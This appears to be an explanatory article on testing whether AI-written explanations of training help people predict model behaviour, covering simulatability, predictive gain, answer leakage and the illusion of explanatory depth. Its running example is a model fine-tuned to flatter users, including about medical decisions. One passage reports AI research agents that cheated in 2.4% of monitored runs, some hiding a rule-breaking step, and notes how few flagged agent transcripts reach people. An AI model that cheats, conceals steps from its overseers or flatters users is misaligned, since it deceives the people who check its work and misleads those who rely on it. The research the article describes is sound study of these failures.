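# Testing whether AI-written explanations of training let people predict what training will do

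## AI-written explanations of training and what they are for

An AI-written explanation of training is one AI system's description, in ordinary language, of what another has learned or will learn from its training. Researchers now use language models to write these explanations for single components of a neural network, whole training runs, and datasets that no model has been trained on yet. Fluent, plausible explanations are easy to produce, but it is harder to establish whether they help. The natural test is whether people who have read an explanation can predict the model's behavior, or the result of the next training run, more accurately than people who have not.

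### How training changes a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For a given text, those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the function. Training means changing the weights, which developers do in stages.

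In pretraining, the first stage, the developer starts from random weights, runs the model over an enormous body of text, and scores it at each position by the probability p it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log p over all positions. The developer uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves every weight a tiny step that way, and repeats this many times. The model learns things like grammar and chemistry because they help lower the loss, without anyone programming them in.

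A model's loss reveals little about what it learned. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts the loss on the company's internal code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If those losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability on the correct next token rose from 37% to a little over 45%. Over that seemingly modest improvement, the models went from fluent conversation to what the essay calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. According to the essay, it was not clear beforehand that those abilities would appear at those losses.

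Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, often a few thousand sample conversations. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, and the weights shift so that the replies in the samples become more probable. The model has already learned a great deal by this point, which is why OpenAI describes fine-tuning as a way to elicit abilities that pretraining has left latent. The model's existing structure also strongly affects how far the effects of fine-tuning spread beyond the samples.

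In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of learning from sample replies supplied by the developer. A person, a program or another model gives each answer a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. Training therefore reinforces whatever earned the reward, which may not be what the developer intended.

### Two explanations of one fine-tuning run

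Take an invented case. A company fine-tunes a chat model on 1,000 conversations about business. In each of them an owner describes a plan, such as opening a second restaurant on borrowed money, and the assistant in the sample calls the plan brilliant whatever its merits. After the run, the company asks an AI system what the model has learned. Two answers are on offer:

- **Explanation A:** the model learned to flatter people about business.
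- **Explanation B:** the model learned to flatter everyone.

Both explanations fit all the training data, since every conversation is about business and every reply is flattering, so rereading the conversations will not show which one is right. They lead to different predictions when a user writes that she has stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets because she feels fine. A reader who believes A expects the fine-tuned model to tell her to speak to her doctor, as it would have before the run, while a reader who believes B expects it to congratulate her.

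A and B could also both be wrong. The model might have learned to flatter anyone who sounds confident, or to behave badly in many ways beyond flattery, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The same 1,000 conversations might also produce A in one model and B in another. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Alignment Forecasting* by asking each prediction question about a particular combination of model, dataset and type of failure.

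One of their sample test items resembles the invented case. A user suggests that putting his entire savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move, and only one of the four available replies encourages him. Explanation A doesn't specify whether personal savings count as business, so its reader can't tell whether the fine-tuned model would choose that reply. An explanation can therefore be true but too vague to predict from. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) raise the same problem for descriptions of network components in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on machine-written explanations. They note that many of the best-performing descriptions are extremely vague.

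If somebody at the company is already worried about the medical question, asking the model directly is better than relying on an explanation. But nobody can ask every question, and the serious surprises tend to come from questions that nobody thought of. Explanation B is useful because it would lead a tester to try questions about medicine, law and family quarrels before any user did. An explanation can also help before the fine-tuning run, when there is no fine-tuned model to question.

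### Why the weights do not settle it

The company has all the model's weights from before and after the run. Subtracting one set from the other gives an exact record of what the run did. The record may consist of billions of small numbers, and no known way of reading them shows whether the flattery is limited to business. A weight has no meaning by itself, because it multiplies a quantity that depends on the text and the other weights, and its effect on the final answer depends on all the computation that follows.

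Much of this calculation passes through neurons, small units arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each number in a list x by a weight, adds up the results and one more adjustable number b, and puts the sum through a simple function f. Its output, a = f(w·x + b), is called its activation. Activations are easier to study than weights, because a researcher can run thousands of passages through the model and see which ones make a given neuron respond strongly. A dictionary of neurons would explain much of the calculation if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things. Atkinson and Feucht point out that a simple explanation of such a neuron may not exist.

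Researchers therefore look for better units than neurons. The activations in one layer at one moment form a list of numbers, h, the model's internal state at that point. A feature is a direction in h (a weighted mixture of activations) that responds to a recognisable kind of input. In 2023 OpenAI's interpretability team started from random directions in GPT-2 XL and adjusted them step by step to make them easier to explain. An AI system could describe the resulting directions far better than the ordinary neurons of the same layer.

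A sparse autoencoder finds features in bulk. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the internal state as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a learned direction, and there are often many times more directions than entries in h. Each f is the strength of one feature on the text at hand. Training penalises both errors in rebuilding h and the use of many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one text. When researchers applied an earlier method of this family to the language model BERT, one of the directions they found was labelled "professional sports teams", and a classifier built on these directions relied heavily on that one to identify sports news.

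The label was added after the decomposition. A sparse autoencoder returns only directions and strengths, so somebody has to look at the texts that activate each feature and write down what they have in common. Because there are thousands or millions of features, another AI system usually does this. Even a complete and correct set of labels would not be enough to predict what the flattery-trained model will tell the woman with the tablets, because its answer depends on the way many features combine.

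### What an AI can explain

The standard terms come from the same 2023 OpenAI work, *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. The **subject model** is the model whose workings, training or behaviour somebody wants explained. The **explainer** is the AI system that writes the explanation. The **simulator** uses the explanation to predict what the subject model, or part of it, will do. In Atkinson and Feucht's summary of the procedure, the subject model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and the much larger GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator. The team ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and gave the explainer the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly. The explainer wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to, and the simulator used it to predict the neuron's activations on a text. The simulation score measures how closely the predictions match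 the real activations.

A simulator can also be a person, and can predict whole answers instead of activations. A **forecaster** is a person or model that predicts the outcome of a training run that has not started or is still in progress.

Explainers work on four quite different objects, and a sentence about one of them is easy to mistake for a sentence about another.

| What the AI explains | What it has to go on | A sample sentence from the flattery case | What a reader should then predict |
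|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron or feature | Texts, with the activation on each token | "Responds to praise of somebody's plan" | Which new texts will activate it |
| One internal state | The activations at a single moment | "The user wants approval; praise is about to follow" | What the model writes next |
| The change made by a fine-tuning run | The model before and after the run | Explanation A or explanation B | Where the two models' answers will differ |
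| What a dataset or training method will do | The data and the training recipe, with no trained model | "This data will spread flattery to medical questions" | How the run will turn out |

Even if the feature label in the top row is accurate, it doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the feature more active, or on which subjects. A description of an internal state covers one moment in one conversation, and the flattery might be absent from the next. One tool developers use to produce such descriptions is a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one turns an internal state into English and the other rebuilds the state from the English. In the table, only explanations A and B describe what the run changed, and nobody can write them until the company has paid for the run and has the resulting model.

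Explainers also differ in how much they can investigate on their own. OpenAI's 2023 explainer worked from the passages it was given. MAIA, a later system for networks that process images, can generate or edit images, check whether the component being explained responds to them, and revise its hypothesis before writing an explanation.

The forecasting system of Chen and colleagues shows that an explanation of a dataset and a forecast can be separate products. An AI agent searches a dataset of 1,000 examples and writes a short report on the harmful patterns in it and how common they are. Further steps turn the report into scores, and a small statistical model combines the scores with other information to estimate the probability that the failure will appear. This probability doesn't explain what is in the dataset, and someone who has only the report must still work out what it implies for the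 model.

### How much of the research AI already does

AI-written explanations of training matter more when people no longer design most training runs and can't describe them from their own knowledge. Large laboratories are moving quickly in that direction. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on its own operations in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rated its AI research and development tasks on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading (AL4) means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction.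 No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

People read few of the agents' transcripts. About 30,000 agents worked at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor flagged roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, went to people. By August, agents in the company's research organisations were working 19 hours for every human hour, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

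These are a company's figures about itself, on a scale that other laboratories do not yet report. Anthropic concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI-generated work carries its own risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a partial outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, but largely to AI assisting human researchers, so the 26% of work that Claude leads should not be read as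 its share of the progress.

Outsiders cannot check much of that assessment either. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify. He defended them by saying that the details would help others go faster.

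One experiment shows what dependence on AI accounts looks like in practice. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the best AI method also beat the best human one, but the humans had no chance to revise theirs, and the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. In an early trial on a frontier model, agents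 built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which came close to the released model's scores on the same ten faults.

The agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues required a "mini-paper" for each, which the agent wrote before training and could not change afterwards. It had to describe the motivation, training objective, data and settings. A second AI system compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in substance. The precaution was reasonable, because monitoring of 1,601 agent runs caught cheating in 2.4% of them, and some of those agents had hidden a step that broke the rules.

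If a paper matches its code, it describes the training accurately. The experiment did not test whether a person who reads the paper could tell how the trained model will behave. It did not need to, because benchmarks showed which methods worked. Much alignment research has no such benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks where human judgement is a weak check, AI-produced research can look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. A manager who has read only explanation A, and found it convincing, could in good faith approve the flattering conversations for training the next chat model.

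## What it means to understand training well enough to predict it

Predictive understanding is the ability to say correctly what a model or a training procedure will do in cases one has not seen. It varies by person and by type of case, and it comes in degrees. A manager who finds explanation A convincing feels that she understands the flattery run, but she may predict its effects well for questions about restaurants and not at all for questions about medicine, and she may be equally confident about both.

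Researchers reached this idea by loosening a stricter one. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called a model simulatable if a person, given the input and the weights, could work through every calculation in reasonable time. A person could do this for a formula with five weights but not for a language model with billions, and no written explanation could change that, because it wouldn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. Lipton added that large enough decision trees and linear models aren't simulatable either, although people commonly regard both as interpretable.

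In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) required only that the person get the right answer, however they reached it. In their forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. The model's actual output counts as the right answer even when the model is wrong. If the flattery-trained model congratulates the woman who has stopped taking her tablets, the correct prediction is that it will congratulate her. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what change to the input would produce some other output.

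Collecting people's suggested changes is slow, so in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead altered the input themselves and asked people to predict what the model would do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also uses this version, with language models. The predictor sees a question, the model's answer and an explanation of that answer, then predicts the model's answer to a different question about the same text.

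### Three things to predict

A company that wants to understand its flattery training run might want its staff to have any of three abilities. Here, M(x) means the answer that model M gives to input x.

The simplest prediction is of the output M(x) for an input x that the person has not seen. The question about the tablets is an example.

Predicting the effect of a change means saying how the answer will differ if the input or the model changes. For example, the woman might add that her doctor agreed to the decision, or an engineer might switch off the feature that responds to praise of somebody's plan.

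Predicting a new training run is a different kind of task. Let T be the training procedure, M₀ the model before fine-tuning and D′ a new dataset, perhaps the same 1,000 conversations with 200 medical ones mixed in. The predictor must say what the model M′ = T(M₀, D′) will answer before it has been trained.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A tester who has chatted with the fine-tuned model for a week may predict its answers very well but have no idea what effect D′ would have. A researcher who has watched many fine-tuning runs may predict that effect fairly well but still be poor at guessing individual answers.

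The classic studies of simulatability test only new and altered inputs to a finished model. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, take a trained model as given and say its training process is not crucial for their purposes. Lipton, however, used the term "algorithmic transparency" for an understanding of the learning procedure itself. For a linear model, one can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. He wrote that modern deep learning lacks this kind of transparency. Evidence that explanations help people predict a finished classifier is therefore at best indirect evidence that they would help people predict the next training run.

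### Predictive gain

People can predict a good deal of a model's behaviour with no explanation at all, because they can guess what a sensible answer would be. An accuracy figure for people who have read an explanation means little until one subtracts what they would have scored anyway. The difference is the predictive gain:

G = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − bᵢ)

N is the number of test cases. For each case i, cᵢ is 1 if the prediction made with the explanation is correct and 0 if it isn't, and bᵢ is the same for the prediction made without it. Suppose the manager answers 40 questions about the fine-tuned model and gets 26 right, then reads explanation B and gets 30 right. Her accuracy with the explanation is 75%, and the gain G is 4/40, or 10 percentage points. If explanation B is wrong, G can easily be negative.

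Hase and Bansal ran what they describe as the first human tests to isolate this quantity. They tested students on two small classifiers, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. The experimenters chose the cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Otherwise a student could score well by judging the reviews herself and assuming the model agreed.

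Before seeing the explanations, students scored about 63% on the reviews and 71% on the incomes, where random guessing would score 50%. Only two of the five explanation methods clearly improved scores on any test. LIME, which fits a simple linear formula around one case and lists the attributes that mattered most, added 11 points on the income data, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. A method that shows a similar known example added 9.5 points on altered inputs, with about the same margin.

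Even these two are less certain than they look. Hase and Bansal compared each method in two data domains and again in two types of test, for a total of 20 overlapping comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, one of them on average would be significant even if no method worked. The sample was 32 students. The study is good evidence that an explanation can look sensible and add little, but it isn't enough to rank the methods.

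### When the explanation gives the answer away

An explanation can produce predictive gain without understanding if it reveals the answer, which researchers call answer leakage. If explanation B ended with "for example, it congratulates users who stop taking their medication", the manager would answer the tablet question correctly whether or not she had understood anything. The forward test, as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, is prone to leakage because many explanations of a single output contain that output. LIME's display, for example, includes the model's predicted probability.

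*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines an explanation as leaking if the simulator can work out the model's output from the explanation without seeing the input. By the paper's estimate, explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time in a dataset of common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time in one about whether one sentence follows from another. The paper doesn't treat leaking as a fault. Good explanations often state their conclusion, so discarding every leaking explanation would discard most of the good ones.

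Their remedy was to sort the cases into leaking and non-leaking groups, compute the gain in each, and average the two:

LAS = ½ (G₀ + G₁)

G₀ is the gain on non-leaking cases and G₁ is the gain on leaking ones. If 80 of 100 explanations leak and G₁ is 30 points and G₀ is −5, then the plain gain is 23 points and the adjusted score is 12.5.

This halves the problem but doesn't remove it. In the example, the score is still well above zero even though the explanations that didn't leak the answer made predictions worse. But using G₀ alone would be too harsh, because the non-leaking group includes every explanation that points to the wrong output.

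A cleaner solution is to explain some cases and test on others, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test. Testing on altered inputs also helps if the alteration often changes the output. Hase and Bansal made sure it did so half the time, since otherwise a student could repeat the original answer. The equivalent rule for a training run is that the explanation has to be finished before the result exists, because an explainer that has already seen how the run turned out can leak the result into its account of the dataset.

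Vague explanations have the opposite problem of giving away too little. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) asks annotators whether an explanation logically implies an answer to the new question, and counts the question as unsimulatable if it doesn't. Precision is then the share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matches the model's real one. This reduces disagreement between annotators who would fill the gaps differently, but it's lenient toward vague explanations. Explanation A doesn't address the question about high-risk investments, so that question would drop out of its precision score, even though the company will still have to decide about it. Hase and Bansal made students predict every case, which penalizes vague explanations.

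### Learning to predict the predictor

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger test and built it so that no explanation was in view when people made their predictions. They call the person a meta-predictor, someone who learns to predict a predictor. The person studies K examples, each consisting of an image, the classifier's verdict and an explanation, and then predicts the verdict on new images that come with no explanation. The score is a ratio:

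Utility-K = P(correct after K examples with explanations) / P(correct after the same examples without them)

A value of 1 means the explanations added nothing. Colin and colleagues combined the scores from several values of K into a single figure for each method. A ratio and a difference can rank methods differently when the baselines differ (going from 50% to 60% and from 80% to 96% both give a ratio of 1.2, but the gains are 10 and 16 points), but here every method in a scenario shared one baseline.

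Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and analysed about 240 in each of three scenarios after screening. Participants went through three rounds, each with five training images followed by a test on seven new ones. Each person saw only one condition. Hase and Bansal had tested the same students twice, always first without explanations and then with them, and Colin and colleagues objected that some of any improvement could come from practice.

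The explanations were heatmaps marking the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier. A control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, in case extra pictures alone made people pay more attention. The results differed sharply between scenarios.

| Task for the participant | Accuracy without explanations, last round | Best method's accuracy, last round | Best method's overall Utility | Unrelated heatmaps, overall Utility |
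|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a husky-or-wolf classifier that relied on the background | 62.9% | 84.1% | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Predict a classifier of two leaf families that laypeople cannot tell apart | 78.6% | 86.3% | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Predict a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes | 58.8% | 62.6% | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The best method in the last round was not always the best overall. For the foxes, no method differed significantly from having no explanation.

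The husky result shows most clearly that an explanation can teach people a rule they then apply on their own. The heatmaps highlighted the snow or the grass, and a participant who noticed could ignore the animal and judge by the background. With the foxes, the heatmaps might highlight the ears of both animals, so a participant would learn where to look but not what about the ears determined the classification. Colin and colleagues found a strong correlation that supports this account. The more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, the less the heatmaps helped. With only three datasets, though, the account is only a reasonable hypothesis.

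Written explanations can fail in the same way. "The run changed how the model answers medical questions" correctly identifies which answers changed, but the reader can't tell from it whether the new answers will be more flattering or more cautious.

Colin and colleagues also tested whether a standard measure of faithfulness predicted usefulness. The measure is how far the classifier's score falls when the pixels that a heatmap marks as important are removed. It did not predict which heatmaps would help people, and in the two scenarios where heatmaps helped, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful.

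These participants were laypeople who spent five to eight minutes choosing between two classes, so the figures don't estimate how well researchers studying a language model would do. The study's design is much more applicable to that setting.

### Whether prediction proves understanding

All these tests assume that predicting a system shows that one understands it. The argument behind the assumption has four premises:

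1. To understand a system is to grasp what its behaviour depends on.
2. Whatever the behaviour depends on has consequences for new cases as well as old ones.
3. A person who grasps the dependences can work out some of those consequences, and so can predict new cases.
4. A person who does not grasp them has no other reliable way to predict new cases.

It would follow that success at predicting new cases shows understanding and that failure shows its absence. This argument is appealing partly because it doesn't rely on the feeling of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) traces distrust of that feeling to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who observed that a bad explanation can resolve a person's perplexity and that science needs accounts "capable of objective test". Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

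The fourth premise is false as it stands. Suppose the company buys an oracle that correctly answers every question about future training runs but never gives a reason. The manager gets a perfect score by consulting it, but she can predict no better than before without it. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, describes a similar case. A person learns from a reliable source that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but she can't see how. Strevens denies that she understands Kepler's laws.

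An oracle would still be useful, because a company making a decision about one dataset and one worry may need only the right answer, without reasons. But it would not prompt anyone to ask about medicine in the first place. An explanation that merely states the answer to a test item is an oracle for that one question, which is why leakage matters.

A memorised table of past runs does a little better. Someone who has learned the outcomes of 500 fine-tuning runs will be right about all 500, and will probably do well on a new run that closely resembles one of them. But if the starting model or the subject of the conversations changes, the table has no matching row. So new test cases must also differ enough from the known runs that looking up the nearest match would fail, and any claim of understanding should come with some account of how much they differed.

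A signal can pass even a test on unfamiliar cases without causing what it predicts. A barometer's needle falls before storms in places where nobody has used one before, because a drop in air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. The same can happen with a dataset. Exclamation marks in the sample replies might predict very well which fine-tuning runs produce flattery, simply because gushing writers use them. Deleting the exclamation marks would then leave the flattery in place, and a manager who thought they caused it would approve the cleaned dataset.

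Philosophers who connect explanation with intervention can most easily explain what is missing here. On James Woodward's view, which Strevens mentions in passing, an explanation may take the form of a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. In the graph for the weather, arrows run from air pressure to both the barometer needle and the storm, but not from the needle to the storm. Someone who grasps the graph can predict both what she will observe and what will happen if she interferes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similar idea from Robert Nozick, for whom understanding places a thing "in a network of possibility", among the ways it could have gone. This is a reason to test people on changes that somebody actually makes to the data or the model, since a sign that is merely correlated with the outcome will fail there.

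None of these cases shows that a person could understand a system without being able to predict it, so one can accept them all and still hold that prediction is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. De Regt (2015) comes close to this view in *Scientific understanding*, where understanding a phenomenon consists in being able to use a theory to predict how the system will behave. On that account, the oracle's owner's perfect score doesn't count as understanding, because she uses no theory.

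The theory also has to be intelligible to the person using it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding* sets out de Regt's criterion that scientists can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences in a given context without doing exact calculations. A reader of explanation B meets that standard if she sees straight away that medical questions are a danger. Whether she does depends on her skills, so the same explanation might give understanding to a researcher but not to a manager, and a result from one group doesn't automatically transfer to the other. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, hold that which theories are intelligible can also change over time.

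Strevens denies that understanding requires prediction. On his view, a person understands why something happened if she grasps a correct explanation of it. People who know what killed the dinosaurs understand the extinction, even if nobody could have predicted it. The same can be true of a training run. Suppose a model starts flattering users because a software fault fed it one file of flattering conversations 50 times, and an engineer finds the fault afterwards. She has explained the flattery correctly, and it would be odd to say she doesn't understand it because she didn't predict the fault.

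A scientist who explains every result afterwards but never forecasts one might be in the engineer's position every time. Or his explanations might be loose enough to fit any result, as explanations A and B both fit the 1,000 conversations. His record of forecasts can't show which is true, but his answers to conditional questions can. One such question is whether the model would still flatter people if the file had gone through only once. The engineer can commit to an answer, and a rerun will show whether she is right. Repeatedly getting such questions wrong is much harder to excuse than failing to foresee an accident.

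De Regt and Strevens also disagree about whether understanding requires truth. For de Regt, the crucial condition is that the theory be intelligible, and even a fictional model may meet it. Strevens requires the explanation to be correct, and gives the example of creationists who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may grasp every step of their story and feel that they understand how the canyon formed, but they don't, because the story is false.

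The gap is narrower than it sounds, because Strevens allows for useful simplification. A model of a gas that sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero is false if taken literally, but he reads it as the true claim that those forces make no difference to the behaviour in question. "The model learned to flatter everyone" could be correct in the same sense. Taken literally, it is almost certainly false, since some user will get a blunt answer. But it may be true if it means that the subject of the conversation makes no difference to whether the model flatters, and an experimenter can test that by varying the subject.

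Prediction tests may also detect understanding that people can't put into words. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about simulatability) imagined someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and comes to see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but can't say what she has learned. Strevens replies that she does grasp an explanation but can't articulate it. She would fail an oral exam, but she might correctly predict the next reversal. Experienced researchers who can sense which training runs will go wrong may also understand more than they can articulate.

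Predictive gain is a good test of understanding when the cases are unfamiliar, the interventions are real, and the explanation doesn't contain the answers. Researchers can arrange all three conditions. A poor score is weaker evidence of poor understanding, especially when the outcome depended on something no reader could have known.

### What the reader has to bring

Readers also differ in what they know before they start. Chen, Feng and colleagues proved something narrower than the claim that explanations work only through intuitions the reader already has. They separate three things a person might want to know about a case: the true answer, the model's answer, and whether the model is wrong. They then ask what an explanation can add if it comes from the model alone.

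Such an explanation can help people predict the model's answer even if they know nothing about the subject. But it can't help them find the true answer or spot the model's errors any better than seeing the model's answer would. The explanation is a function of the model, so once the input and the model are fixed, it adds no information about the truth. The proof assumes that the model has already used anything it contains that could improve its answer. Any extra help has to come from what the person knows about the task.

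They illustrate this with an alien who reads no human language and studies a classifier of news topics. An explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that this string of symbols goes with the label "sports" and use that to predict the classifier's output. But the alien cannot tell whether the classifier is right, because it does not know what basketball is.

The accompanying experiment, with 242 people, measured trust in a model rather than the ability to predict it. Participants saw a model's verdict and an explanation as they judged whether someone earned more than $50,000. When education and age were relabelled "feature A" and "feature B", people agreed with the model 71% of the time, against 54% when they could see the real names. Among people who believed that education matters more than age, agreement was 91% when the explanation highlighted education and 84%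 when it highlighted age, although the model's verdicts were the same. Chen, Feng and colleagues say that these results do not directly confirm the theorems. The results do show people using background beliefs to decide how much weight to give an explanation, and relying on the model when they had no such beliefs.

In the flattery case, a reader with no medical knowledge could in principle learn from explanation B that the model will congratulate the woman with the tablets, but the reader would need to know something about blood pressure to see that this is dangerous. Explanations can also add to what people know. For example, a highlighted word may reveal a pattern in the world that nobody had noticed, but the reader still has to connect that pattern with something they already know.

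The theorems hold the model fixed, so they do not cover new training runs. The same reasoning suggests that predicting a new run requires more of the reader, because an explanation of one fine-tuned model is about that model. To predict the effect of training on another dataset or from another starting model, the reader also needs some belief about how training effects carry over, which the explanation may not supply. A researcher who has seen training on a narrow task change a model's behavior more broadly will draw conclusions from explanation B that a newcomer can't.

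A gain of zero is hard to interpret because the explanation may have been bad, the reader may have already known its contents, or she may have lacked the background to use it. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend measuring, for comparison, how much explanations written by people improve others' performance on the same task. If an experienced researcher's account of a run improves the reader's predictions and the AI's account does not, the reader's background does not explain why the AI's account failed to help.

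## Feeling that one understands, and how far it can be trusted

A manager may finish reading explanation B convinced that she now understands the flattery run, even if her predictions have not improved. Felt understanding is a person's sense of how well they understand something. Researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating, often from 1 to 7. A rating takes seconds and needs no test cases, so it is a tempting substitute for a prediction test.

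Felt understanding is easy to confuse with trust, which is an attitude towards the model. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, also separate trust from reliance, which is behaviour. A person who knows too little to decide for herself may follow a model's advice without trusting it, or she may agree with the model by coincidence. In the flattery case, more felt understanding should mean less trust, because the manager thinks she has understood that the model flatters everyone.

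Satisfaction is a judgement of the explanation. A reader can find it clear and detailed enough for her purposes while knowing that there is a lot about the model she doesn't understand. Her confidence in a prediction is the probability she gives to one answer, such as a 90% chance that the model will congratulate the woman who has stopped taking her tablets. Of all these, only this probability can be compared directly with what the model does.

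### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they understand how everyday things work much better than they do, and that trying to explain those things brings their ratings down. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
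2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, with each step causing the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Researchers usually measure the illusion of explanatory depth as the drop in people's average rating of their own understanding after they try to explain something, as *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes. Someone who rates their understanding of zips at 5 before trying to explain them and at 3 afterwards has dropped two points.

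Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta), a difference that general overconfidence would not explain. Later researchers have reported the illusion in experts as well as novices, and Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one’s understanding*, studied it in children as young as kindergarten age. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

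One proposed cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work. Another is that explanations have no obvious end point, so it is harder for a person to tell whether she has fully explained a lock than whether she knows the capital of Peru. Both apply to training. Someone who reads that "fine-tuning strengthened the feature for praise" learns the name of a part and may think the explanation is complete, without knowing when the feature fires or what else has to happen for the model to flatter users.

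The drop needs to be interpreted with caution. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that some people hear "How does this work?" as a question about how to use the thing, so their first rating may be an accurate answer to an easier question. And according to *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, explaining one phenomenon can lower people's ratings for an unrelated one. Some of the drop may therefore come from people becoming more modest in general, rather than from discovering particular gaps in their knowledge of zips. More fundamentally, the standard score compares two ratings, and neither shows how much a person can do with what she knows.

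### The illusion in explanations of models

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the illusion in people reading explanations of a machine-learning model, and added a prediction test. Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending site. The model combined the votes of 100 decision trees to predict each borrower's risk of default from seven attributes. The explanations came from SHAP, a method that divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the attributes. For one borrower, having three or more dependants took 7 percentage points off the average risk of 32%.

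The explanations appeared in a coloured table of 16 borrowers. Participants could load another 16, or invent a borrower and see what the model predicted. Forty people recruited through a university mailing list did the study on a video call with a moderator, and 107 online workers, all with degrees, did it alone. The online group first spent a few minutes with predictions that had no explanations. Both groups explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved, took a test of eight predictions and saw their results. They rated their understanding after each stage. On the 7-point scale, a 4 meant understanding which attributes mattered more, and a 7 meant understanding the effect of each value and how the attributes interacted.

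| Stage just completed | Mean rating, moderated group | Mean rating, online group |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
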